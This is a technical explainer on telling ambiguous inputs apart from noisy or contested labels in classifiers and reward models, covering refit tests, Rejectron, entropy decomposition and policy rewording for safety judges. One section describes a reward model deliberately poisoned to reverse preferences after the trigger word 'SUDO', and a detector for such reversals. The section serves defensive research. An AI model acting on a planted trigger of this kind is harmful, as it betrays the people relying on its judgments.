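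### The cost of the opposite answer

For an input x and a baseline classifier h₀, the cost of the opposite answer is

$$c(x) = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}:\; h(x) \ne h_0(x)} \hat R(h) \;-\; \hat R(h_0)$$

where R̂ is the error rate on the labels. The input is ambiguous at tolerance ε exactly when c(x) ≤ ε, because the near-optimal set then contains a model that contradicts the baseline on x. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener call this quantity the disbelief index. They use it in selective classification, the study of classifiers that can abstain. Their classifier abstains when the index is low.

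In the comment example, suppose the hypothesis space contains all 16 rules that depend only on whether a comment contains the insult word and whether it contains an attack. The moderators marked 380 of the 400 comments with both features as violations, and 30 of the 600 with neither, so they mislabeled 5% of each group. The baseline is the attack rule, which makes 50 errors.

| New comment | Baseline | Best rule that gives the opposite answer | Errors | Cost |
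|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | pass | the word rule or the "either" rule | 50 | 0 |
| Attack only | flag | the word rule or the "both" rule | 50 | 0 |
| Word and attack | flag | pass everything | 410 | 360 errors (36 points) |
| Neither | pass | flag everything | 590 | 540 errors (54 points) |

The test separates the two kinds of comment so clearly because no rule in this space can pass one comment with both features while flagging the other 400.

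Marx and colleagues ran this test for every person in their training data. They wrote each refit as a mixed-integer program, an exact optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers (here, a 0 or 1 for each person, recording whether the model gets that person wrong). If the solver runs out of time, it still returns lower and upper limits on the refitted model's error. An input is definitely ambiguous if the upper limit is within the tolerance, and definitely not if the lower limit is outside it. Once they had the refitted models' errors, they could calculate the ambiguity at every tolerance without fitting anything again.

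In one case from the COMPAS data, the baseline predicted that a person would be rearrested. The refit model predicted the opposite, with the same error as the baseline to one decimal place on both training and new data. The two models gave nearly everyone else the same prediction. The choice of model affected some groups more than others. In the data on violent rearrests, competing models with error within one percentage point of the baseline's could change the prediction for 73% of African-American defendants and 37% of white ones.

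The exact refit is slow and works only for linear classifiers, as Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, point out. They propose approximations that they found up to 10,000 times faster, with comparable results. One of these looks for a competing model that changes many answers at once. It trains a new classifier θ with the usual loss, subject to the condition

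$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; d_\theta(x)\, d_{\text{best}}(x)\big) \le \gamma$$

where d is an input's signed distance from each classifier's boundary. The product is positive only when both classifiers put the input on the same side, so a smaller γ leaves less room for agreement. This works for support vector machines with curved boundaries as well as for linear classifiers. However, a classifier can partly satisfy the condition by shrinking all its distances without changing any answers, so we still have to count the changed answers afterwards.

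For a reward model, the equivalent test reverses the order of two responses. If the reward model is a linear head on a frozen language model, we can estimate the cost without refitting. Let m be the difference between the two responses' scores and u the Laplace uncertainty about their ranking, with the second derivatives of the total training loss as the matrix H. To a good approximation near the best fit, the smallest increase in loss that brings the two responses level is

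$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{u}\right)^2$$

Suppose the first response scores 1 point higher. With u = 0.1, giving both responses the same score would add 50 to the loss, so the labels firmly support the ranking. With u = 2, it would add only 0.125, so the recorded choices are just 1.13 times as probable under the original model as under one that scores the responses equally.

### When every answer is cheap to change

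The test fails on large networks because their hypothesis space contains almost every conceivable rule. A large network can memorise the exact wording of one comment with both features, pass it, and still flag the other 400. The number of errors then drops from 360 to zero, so every input looks ambiguous. Measuring the error on held-out comments doesn't help, because the refitted network gives the same answers on them as before.

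This can happen even with a linear head. Suppose each embedding has 4,096 numbers and we have 1,000 labelled comments plus the new one. Unless one of these 1,001 embeddings is an exact linear combination of the others, a linear head can fit any set of labels for them, including the moderators' 50 mistakes and whichever answer we force for the new comment.

A hypothesis space can also be too small for the test. If none of the competing models can express the right rule, they may all give the same answer for that reason alone, so Ali and colleagues assume that their space is complex enough for the data. The space must contain the real alternatives without also allowing an exception for every comment.

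One remedy is to limit how far the weights can move during the refit, either by penalizing distance from the baseline's weights or by stopping after a few training steps. This works best for a linear head. If a comment and a labelled comment have embeddings of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the smallest weight change that lowers the first comment's score by 1 also lowers the labelled comment's score by 0.9. The labels on similar comments therefore limit how far the refit can move a comment's score.

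A weight limit works only if real alternatives are closer to the baseline than memorised exceptions are, and in a deep network they may not be. Switching from the word rule to the attack rule could require changes throughout the network, and a tight limit would then rule out the alternative we were looking for. Raw distance between weights is also partly arbitrary, because in many networks we can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any answer.

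Another remedy is to force the opposite answer on some of a group of similar inputs and check whether the answers to the rest change too. For example, given 50 word-only comments, we can force the opposite answer on 25. If the answers to the other 25 also change, while answers to labelled comments stay the same, the network has probably found a different rule. If they don't change, it has probably memorised the first 25. Forcing the opposite answer on all 50 isn't enough, since a network that can memorise one comment can probably memorise 50.

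This assumes we can tell which comments belong together. If we grouped comments by the insult word alone, most comments in the group would also contain attacks, so any change would fit the labels much worse, even though the comments with the word but no attack are ambiguous. Paraphrases of a single comment make a safer group, but they may share phrasing that the network can memorise.

We can also compare how hard it is to change the network's answer on this input with how hard it is on ordinary inputs. Counting errors is too coarse for this, because a network that memorises will usually make none, so we need a finer measure such as the rise in training loss or the number of training steps before the answer changes. We first measure this on, say, 200 new comments whose answers the labels clearly settle. We then treat a comment as ambiguous if its answer is easier to change than the answers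 for 95% of them, which wrongly flags about 5% of ordinary comments.

The comparison is fair only if the 200 comments resemble the one we are testing in other respects, such as length. The answer for a 5,000-word comment might be easy to change only because no labelled comment is that long. We should probably combine the last two remedies. We would force the opposite answer on half of a group of comments, measure how far the change spreads, and compare that with the result for an equally large group of ordinary comments.

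Refitting is also expensive. Testing 10,000 comments separately would take 10,000 refits.

### Testing a whole batch with Rejectron

Rejectron tests a batch of unlabelled inputs together and usually needs only a few refits. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, designed it for classifiers that face new inputs of any kind, including inputs an adversary has chosen. It takes n labelled inputs, a batch of n unlabelled ones, and an error allowance ε, which has a different role from the tolerance on competing models. It then works as follows:

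1. Train a classifier h on the labels.
2. Search the hypothesis space for a classifier c that agrees with h on the training inputs but contradicts it on as much of the batch as possible.
3. If c contradicts h on no more than a share ε of the batch, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2 with the rest of the batch.

In step 2, Rejectron chooses the c with the highest value of

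$$s(c) = \frac{\text{conflicts with } h \text{ on the remaining batch}}{n} \;-\; \Lambda \cdot \frac{\text{conflicts with } h \text{ on the training inputs}}{n}$$

The weight Λ is normally n + 1. A single conflict on the training inputs then subtracts more than conflicts on the entire batch could add, so c has to agree with h on every training input.

This search needs only ordinary training. Rejectron builds an artificial dataset that contains each training input Λ times, labelled with h's answer, and each remaining batch input once, labelled with the opposite of h's answer. The classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset is c. Training on these labels pushes c to disagree with h on the batch as far as matching h on the training inputs allows. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so with ε = 0.05 there are fewer than 20 rounds.

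Suppose a batch of 1,000 comments from the platform includes 60 with only the word and 40 with only an attack, and training in step 1 returns the word rule. The attack rule contradicts it on 100 comments, the "either" rule on 40, and the "both" rule on 60. Rejectron therefore chooses the attack rule and rejects all 100 comments. It stops in the next round because no conflicts remain, and the word rule is right about the other 900 comments.

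### What Rejectron guarantees

The guarantee assumes that the correct rule is in the hypothesis space and that the labels are correct. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining batch, the correct rule would contradict h on that share while agreeing with it on every training input. Rejectron would then have found a classifier in step 2 that contradicted h at least as often, and continued. So when Rejectron stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining batch. Rejectron also never rejects a training input, so it should rarely reject new inputs from the same source.

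Goldwasser and colleagues set ε to

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the errors on the batch and the rejections among new inputs from the training source are at most ε\*. Here d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis space, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. An adversary can choose the batch after seeing h and the training data, and the guarantee still holds.

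Rejectron's guarantees are weak with only 1,000 labels. The 16 comment rules have a VC dimension of 4, because they can label the four kinds of comment in every possible way. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, ε\* is 30%. If we set ε to 30%, Rejectron would stop immediately and reject nothing, since the largest conflict is only 10%. With 100,000 labels, ε\* falls to 3.8%. We can choose ε = 0.05 with 1,000 labels, as in the example, and the 5% limit on errors still holds. But the corresponding limit on rejections is then above 100%, so Rejectron could reject every input without exceeding it.

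A linear head on an embedding of 4,096 numbers has a VC dimension of 4,097, so bringing ε\* down to 5% would take about 90 million labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some hypothesis spaces, no method can get errors and rejections below the order of √(d/n), so better analysis could not remove the problem for those spaces. In ordinary learning, where new inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, errors can fall as fast as d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

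The guaranteed limit on rejections depends on how much the batch differs from the training data, because a batch completely unlike that data may deserve to be rejected entirely. For inputs drawn from a new source, the share rejected is at most the share rejected from the training source plus the total variation distance between the two sources, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of inputs. In the comment example, Rejectron rejected exactly 10%, which equals that distance if comments with both features and comments with neither keep their 40:60 ratio in deployment.

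Since Rejectron needs no labels for the batch, a platform could use it on private messages that moderators are not allowed to read. When decisions can't wait for a full batch, Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest running the check afterwards, for instance once a day. They warn against using the method as a substitute for representative training data. If few of the labelled comments are in a certain dialect, Rejectron may reject many harmless comments from people who use that dialect.

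Testing the batch together can also expose repeated attacks. If a spammer finds one attack that the classifier passes and posts it 500 times, the comment may seem ordinary on its own, but Rejectron can find a classifier that contradicts h on half the batch. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this idea on images of eight lower-case letters. They took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to one pixel. They also tested SelectiveNet, a network that learns to abstain when it is unsure, but without access to the batch. Its error rate was 77% on a set that included these copies, against less than 1% on a set that included capital letters.

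They compared SelectiveNet with a basic version of URejectron, which does not use labels to decide what to reject. The full URejectron searches for two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but conflict on the batch. The basic version trains a classifier to tell the batch from the training inputs and rejects whatever clearly comes from the batch. With a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate and rejected few ordinary letters on both test sets.

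Ignoring the labels can cause unnecessary rejections. Suppose each rule in the hypothesis space flags comments whose number of insults falls within some range. If comments with two and ten insults are labelled as violations, then a comment with five must be a violation too. URejectron could still reject the comment with five, because a rule that flags only five insults and a rule that flags nothing agree on the two labelled comments but disagree on this one. Both rules get the labelled comments wrong, but URejectron does not check for this. On a platform, the basic version might also reject comments merely because they mention this week's news.

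Rejectron fails with a large network for the same reason that the test on a single input does. The network can memorise h's answer to every training input and the opposite answer to every input in the batch, and Rejectron would then reject the whole batch. As with groups, we can instead train c on half of the batch and reject inputs in the other half only where c contradicts h. But the proof doesn't cover this version, whose results depend on which alternative rules the network learns.

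### The price of noisy labels

The guarantee so far assumes that some classifier in the hypothesis space makes no errors. Goldwasser and colleagues relax this by assuming that at least one has an error rate of at most η (eta) on both the training source and the new source. η measures how well the best single classifier fits both sources, so it is not simply the share of labels that annotators got wrong. Rejectron needs η as an input because it uses η to lower Λ and let c disagree with h on a few training inputs.

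Even a small η can leave serious ambiguity. Suppose that ten kinds of comment each make up 1% of the training source and 10% of deployment. The policy forbids one of the ten, but moderators passed every comment in the training source, including the forbidden ones. The hypothesis space has ten rules, each flagging a different kind. The correct rule disagrees with 1% of the training labels and makes no errors in deployment, so η = 0.01, but nothing in the data shows which rule is correct.

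If we pass all ten kinds, we make errors on 10% of deployment. If we reject all ten, we reject 10% of comments from the training source. Rejecting some and passing the rest gives the same expected total of 10% (√0.01). Flagging any of them would be worse. More labels of the same quality would not help.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a worst-case lower bound on the sum of a method's expected errors on new inputs and its rejections of inputs from the training source. For one hypothesis space with a VC dimension of only 1, for every method there is some data on which this sum is at least √(η/8), or 3.5% when η = 0.01. A method can do better on easier data, but no method can guarantee a lower sum for every hypothesis space.

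Rejectron's guarantee is of the same order but much weaker in practice. With unlimited data and η = 0.01, it allows errors of up to 2√(2η) + 2η, or 30%, and rejections of up to 4√(2η), or 57%. These limits add up to about 25 times the 3.5% minimum. With η = 0.05, the limit on rejections exceeds 100%.

Random mistakes do less harm than the systematic ones in this example. Rejectron uses the labels only to train h and then compares c with h's answers. In the running example, the moderators' 50 mistakes don't change which rules fit best, so Rejectron still rejects the same 100 comments. Goldwasser and colleagues recover the original guarantee, with a negligible change, when each label has its own chance of being wrong, up to a limit q below one half. They first use N extra labelled examples to correct the training labels, where N is of the order of

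$$\frac{d\,n^2}{\delta^2(1-2q)^2}$$

For the 16 comment rules, with n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and q = 0.05, the formula gives about 2 billion, ignoring an unspecified constant. The original 1,000 comments are already enough here because about 95% of the labels for each kind of comment agree, but the formula also has to cover much harder cases.

### Detecting unstable preferences

A different kind of test looks inside a single reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) calls a model's preference unstable if the model ranks two responses correctly but reverses the order after a change that preserves their meaning. The study tested four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of change:

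- GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the scores, for up to 15 rounds or until the ranking reversed.
- The researchers added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.
- They inserted the trigger word "SUDO" into the prompt. One model had been deliberately trained on poisoned data to respond to this word.

On a set of human comparisons about harmlessness, paraphrasing reversed 31% to 53% of the rankings the models had got right. The warnings and endorsements reversed 27% to 76%, and the trigger reversed 92.5% in the poisoned model.

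To detect these reversals, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder took activations from the reward model's twelfth layer as input and had 16,384 features. For each pair, the researchers averaged each feature over each response and took the absolute difference between the two averages. They then trained a small classifier on these differences to tell reversed pairs from unaltered ones. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier directly on the activations.

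| Change to the harmlessness pairs | Accuracy with raw activations | Accuracy with sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 51–56% | 92–95% |
| Warning and endorsement | 69–79% | 94–98% |
| Trigger word (poisoned model only) | 54% | 93% |

The advantage was smaller for paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Accuracy there was 79% to 96% with sparse features and 68% to 82% with raw activations.

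These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work on new kinds of change. In one model, accuracy on paraphrases fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote them instead of GPT-4o. Accuracy on added warnings and endorsements fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when they were worded differently. The classifier also learned to distinguish altered pairs that reversed the ranking from unaltered pairs, so it may partly detect the alteration rather than the reversal. A better test would include paraphrases that left the ranking unchanged. The added phrases may also change human preferences, since a reader might reasonably mark down an answer that ends with a warning that it could be harmful or misleading.

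Even a perfect detector of unstable preferences would not detect ambiguity. It would compare one model's answers to two versions of the same content, whereas ambiguity is about whether different models give different answers to the same input. Suppose a comment contains an insult word but no attack, and a paraphrase of it keeps the word. The word rule and the attack rule would both pass a stability check, because each gives the paraphrase the same answer as the original, yet the two rules give the comment opposite answers.

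A preference can also be unstable without being ambiguous. About 10% of the poisoned model's training examples taught it to reverse its preferences after the trigger word. A model that ignored the trigger would get most of those labels wrong, so its error would exceed any reasonable tolerance. The remaining competing models would all reverse their rankings after the trigger, so comparing them would reveal no disagreement.

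Instability can still help moderators find errors. If a safety classifier flags a comment but passes a faithful paraphrase of it, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, and moderators can tell this without a second model or a new label.

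## Telling ambiguity from label noise and contested labels

Competing models are only one source of uncertainty about an input. The table shows four causes as they might appear in the comment example.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Competing models differ | Comments with the insult word but no attack, which are missing from the original 1,000 | Label a few of them |
| Labels are randomly wrong | Tired moderators mislabel 5% of comments | Ask several moderators about each comment and improve quality control |
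| Careful annotators differ | The policy leaves it open whether quoting an insult is abuse, or moderators disagree about how much rudeness to allow | Clarify the policy, or decide whose values it should follow |
| Labels are wrong in a pattern | Moderators pass every attack written in slang they don't know | Find evidence other than more labels of the same kind |

Choosing the wrong remedy can waste a lot of work. If moderators are evenly split over quoted insults, asking 100 more would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't settle what the classifier should do.

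### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

The standard way to separate ambiguity from the other causes uses entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. If a classifier gives a comment a probability p of being a violation, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 when p is 50%. For K models with probabilities p₁ to p_K and an average of p̄, the disagreement score is

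$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

The score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the score epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about the model) and the subtracted term aleatoric uncertainty (uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew the model). *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets the score as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce our uncertainty about the label.

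In the comment example, moderators get 5% of labels wrong, so a well-calibrated version of each rule gives a probability of 95% to comments it flags and 5% to those it passes.

| Comment | Probabilities from the four models | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Word and attack | all 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
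| A kind on which moderators divide evenly | all 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Attack in slang that moderators always miss | all 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 50% for both the word-only comment and the one that divides moderators, so it can't distinguish them. The disagreement score separates them because the models' predictions differ only on the word-only comment.

The model's score cannot separate random mistakes from contested labels. If half the labels on some kind of comment mark it as a violation, a good model gives it a score of 50%, whether the moderators were guessing or firmly disagreed. The score also cannot reveal consistent errors, because a slang comment that moderators mislabel the same way each time looks like an easy case.

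For reward models, we can apply the same formula to the Bradley–Terry probability that one response beats another.

### When the split fails

The calculation assumes that each model's probabilities reflect how often moderators give each label. A network that has memorised its training labels breaks this assumption. Suppose moderators divide evenly on some kind of comment, and each model has fitted individual labels so closely that it gives a probability of either 99% or 1%, depending on its random seed. If half the models give each answer, the score is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. That is higher than the score for the word-only comment, even though this comment is contested and one more label would not settle the disagreement.

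Models whose probabilities are too close to 50% cause the opposite error. If two models give 60% and 40%, they return different verdicts, but their disagreement score is only 0.03 bits. Rescaling the probabilities to match held-out labels can correct both errors for ordinary comments. It may not work for word-only comments, because none of the held-out labels are for comments of that kind.

The score is also 0 on a word-only comment if the models are so alike that they have all learned the word rule. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which the disagreement part shrinks as models gain capacity. The paper traces some of this to the formula itself. With N models, certain combinations of the two parts cannot occur when the average entropy is below 1/N bits, or 0.2 bits for an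 ensemble of five. For example, five models that are each completely certain score either 0 or at least 0.72. Larger ensembles reduce this effect.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether the two quantities are suitable measures. One objection, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats, is that the score is not highest under complete ignorance. If complete ignorance means that the models' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is 0.28 bits, well below the 0.71 bits for the word-only comment. Yet half of all pairs of models give opposite verdicts under complete ignorance, only slightly fewer than for the word-only comment. Conflicting pairs are therefore worth counting as well when looking for ambiguous inputs. An input with many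 conflicts but a low score needs a closer look, because the models may be poorly calibrated or the labels may be contested.

The two parts also tend to be correlated in practice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found such a strong correlation on ImageNet that the estimates hardly measured different things. Some correlation is unavoidable because unusual images can also be hard for people to label, but the paper put this rank correlation at no more than 0.45. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 study in which existing estimators of model uncertainty did little better than chance once the labels were substantially uncertain.

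A team can check whether the split works on its own data. It first picks two features, such as profanity and threats, and removes every training comment that has only one of them, which makes those comments ambiguous. It then collects a second set of comments that divided many moderators evenly. After retraining, the disagreement score should be high on the removed comments and low on the contested ones. If it isn't, the team should not use the score to decide which comments need a label and which need a clearer policy.

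### Repeated labels

Asking several moderators to label the same comment separates causes that the entropy formula cannot. If five moderators each make random mistakes 5% of the time, they would split 3–2 on a clear comment only 2.3% of the time. If moderators as a whole are evenly divided on a comment, the five would split 3–2 about 63% of the time. A team that sees 150 such splits among 1,000 comments can attribute about 23 to carelessness and needs another explanation for the rest.

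Asking the same moderator again a few weeks later also helps separate random errors from disagreement about the policy. If a moderator made random errors 5% of the time, their two answers would differ about 9.5% of the time. Moderators who interpret the policy differently would mostly give the same answer again.

If a comment is ambiguous but not contested, the new labels will usually agree. For example, moderators know that a word-only comment is acceptable, and the models disagree only because nobody had asked moderators to label such comments. Labels also agree when moderators make patterned errors, so agreement suggests the labels are correct only if the moderators can recognise a violation. Asking people from a different background, such as speakers of the slang in question, is more informative than asking more people from the same team.

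Contested labels are common in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the individual labels behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving out cases where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 excluded the pairs with the most disagreement.

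Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes for the annotators' disagreement. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Underspecified prompts were a cause in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than annotators' mistakes. But they judged this from the texts without asking the annotators, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length decided the vote. When three of the researchers coded the same pairs independently, their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 to 0.59).

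Some disagreement comes from the form of the question. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, points out that annotators who must choose between two nearly equal videos break the tie subjectively, which adds noise. Letting them mark a tie would avoid this.

### Whether reward models recognise divided preferences

Collecting several labels for every pair is expensive, so a reward model that could predict which pairs divide annotators would be useful. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can do this, using models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two larger public ones. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small difference between the two responses' scores as a sign of division. They used AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well this separated strongly divided pairs from pairs with high agreement.

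| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | not tested |
| Predicts a mean and variance for each response | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicts the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

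The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than just the majority label. One likely reason is that pairs that strongly divide people often differ in obvious ways, such as length, which also produce a large score gap. A large gap therefore doesn't mean that people would agree.

The models that predict a spread of opinion did better, and were about as accurate at predicting which response people preferred. A model with an AUROC of 0.65 isn't good enough to replace repeated labels, but it can help decide where to collect them. Zhang and colleagues used the best of these models to rank the prompts in WildBench, a public benchmark, by how divisive their responses were. Of the 50 highest-ranked prompts, 21 had some responses that complied and others that refused, and 8 were underspecified.

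*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes models that can predict a distribution with several peaks, and they did so more often on responses that strongly divided human raters. Several peaks suggest that raters fall into opposing groups, whereas a single wide peak could equally come from careless ratings around a common view.

Pairwise labels alone limit what these models can learn. A Bradley–Terry model gives 50% both when everyone finds two responses equally good and when people divide evenly between them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse models that give each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s. The probability that response y beats y′ is then

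$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot fix the size of either.

Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no questions about each response are enough to determine both its average rating, r, and the spread of opinions about it, s. Suppose people are asked whether a response is "acceptable" (a rating of at least 0) and whether it is "good" (at least 1). If 84% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, then r = 1 and s is about 1. If 98% call another response acceptable and 50% call it good, then r is again 1 but s is only about 0.5. In a direct comparison, each response would be preferred 50% of the time, which would not show that opinions vary much more about the first.

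Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried on four datasets with divided preferences. However, they generated the answers to the two questions from the scores of other reward models or language-model judges, so the resulting variance may reflect variation in those scores as well as disagreement among people.

None of these experiments tested whether an ensemble's disagreement score can separate contested pairs from ambiguous ones. The models estimate how people split over a pair, which is a different task from finding pairs whose labels support more than one answer.

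### Unclear policy or different values

When repeated labels show that a comment is contested, moderators can help explain why by writing down their reasons, which often show that they applied different parts of the policy. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that this adds work and that people often cannot report accurately how they decided. Language models used as annotators have a similar problem.

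Oesterling and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement. Annotators may have misunderstood the task, which calls for better training and quality control. The policy may be unclear, which calls for better wording. Or annotators may have different values, which calls for a decision about how to include their views. The researchers try to identify the source from the labels alone, by fitting a simple model of each annotator's implicit policy:

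1. List concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and mark which ones are present in each text. For one dataset, GPT-4o and an automatic clean-up produced a list of 483.
2. For each annotator, fit a model that predicts "unsafe" from these concepts. It is either a weighted sum with no negative weights or a short list of rules such as "unsafe if A and B are both present".
3. Compare the models of different annotators and look for concepts or rules that only one of them uses.

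The first test used five language models that labelled two safety datasets. The simple models predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly. In a second test, one annotator was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference.

They then turned to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The task was to judge the chatbot's response and not the user's message. They compared the rules for each person with rules fitted to labels from safety experts, and found three patterns:

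- Some people marked a conversation as unsafe because the user was abusive, even when the chatbot had responded safely. They had misunderstood the task.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The policy didn't make clear whether that was enough.
- Others objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which the policy also left open.

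Judgments also differed between groups of annotators. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject. Millennial annotators tended to mark this as unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. A majority vote would hide such differences, and a classifier trained on the result would learn only the majority's judgment.

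Because the method has at most 350 labels from each person, several sets of rules could fit one person's labels equally well. Oesterling and colleagues found that some rules unique to a group were just another way to describe conversations on which the groups agreed. A difference between two fitted models is therefore a reason to ask the annotators about particular conversations before changing the policy.

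Rewording the policy is a more direct way to test why moderators disagree. A platform could add the sentence "quoting an insult to report it is allowed" and ask the same moderators again. If they now agree, the old wording caused the disagreement. If they all understand the new sentence and still disagree, their values probably differ. The two causes overlap, because choosing the new sentence may mean choosing between values.

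### Rewording the policy for a safety judge

A safety judge is a language model that reads a policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then returns "safe" or "unsafe". Since the judge takes the policy as input, researchers can reword the policy without collecting labels or retraining. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded policies to study when verdicts change.

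The study used 500 records from two public benchmarks. One of them, ASSEBench, has a strict and a lenient human label for each record. Records whose two labels differed counted as ambiguous, and the rest as clear. Each judge assessed each record three times under the original policy and once under each of five rewritten versions. Three of the rewrites changed only sentence structure, vocabulary or the position of the exceptions, and three human annotators had to agree that the meaning was the same. The other two changed the emphasis slightly, for instance from "must not" to "should avoid".

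GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 records, and three other small models each judged about 200 to 250 usable records. On the ASSEBench records, Weng and colleagues classed 53–72% of the changed verdicts as explainable, because the record was ambiguous or the rewrite had changed the emphasis. They classed 18–43% as unreasonable, because the record was clear and the policy's meaning had not changed.

Half of the ASSEBench sample was ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full dataset, so the unreasonable share would probably be higher in the full dataset. But moving an exception to the front might make it seem more important, so Weng and colleagues treat 18–43% as an upper bound. Without that rewrite, the range is 15.1–34.4%.

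Some verdicts also change without any rewording. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 6.8% of repeated assessments under an identical policy. Rewrites with the same meaning added only 1.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. They added 3.5 to 7.6 points for the other three small models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, rewrites added no changes beyond those seen under an identical policy, yet 31% of its changed verdicts still counted as unreasonable. This suggests that many of them were random variation in the judge, not responses to the new wording. A team testing the effect of wording should also rerun the original policy and subtract the rate of change it finds.

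All the judges responded to real changes in the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. A record whose verdict changes only in this test is probably close to the policy's threshold, and people need to decide where that threshold should be.

### Policies that support more than one answer

Sometimes the written policy gives no single correct label. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark that scores AI agents on customer-service tasks. Cao first checked each clause for situations it did not cover, missing edge cases, unclear interactions with other clauses and unstated assumptions. Cao then examined failed tasks to see whether the agent had relied on an unclear clause in a way that a competent human employee could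 defend.

The first stage found 17 loopholes, 15 of them in the airline policy. They fell into five types: situations the policy doesn't cover, missing edge cases, conflicting clauses, undefined conditions, and rules that are clear separately but not in combination. The basic economy rules are an example of the last type. Passengers may not change a basic economy flight but may upgrade the cabin, and the policy leaves unclear whether they may change the flight after upgrading.

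Three models attempted each of the 164 tasks four times. Loopholes affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks, where the booking software blocked the disputed actions. The average success rate was 37% on the affected airline tasks and 51% on the others. The effect on each model's score is uncertain, because each model made only 28 attempts at the seven affected tasks, which may also have been harder for other reasons. For two of the models, the gap was about 5 percentage points, or between one and two attempts.

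A later version of the benchmark revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depended on the same basic economy rules, but its answers allowed the upgrade trick in one and refused it in the other. If developers trained a classifier on labels like these, the contradiction would look like random noise. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would settle both tasks and any future ones.

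The clause check needs no model or labels, so a platform can use it before asking moderators anything. For a rule against abuse, the platform would ask, for example, whether the rule covers quotations or insults to companies, and how it combines with an exemption for news reports. Deciding which readings are defensible still takes judgement.

### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

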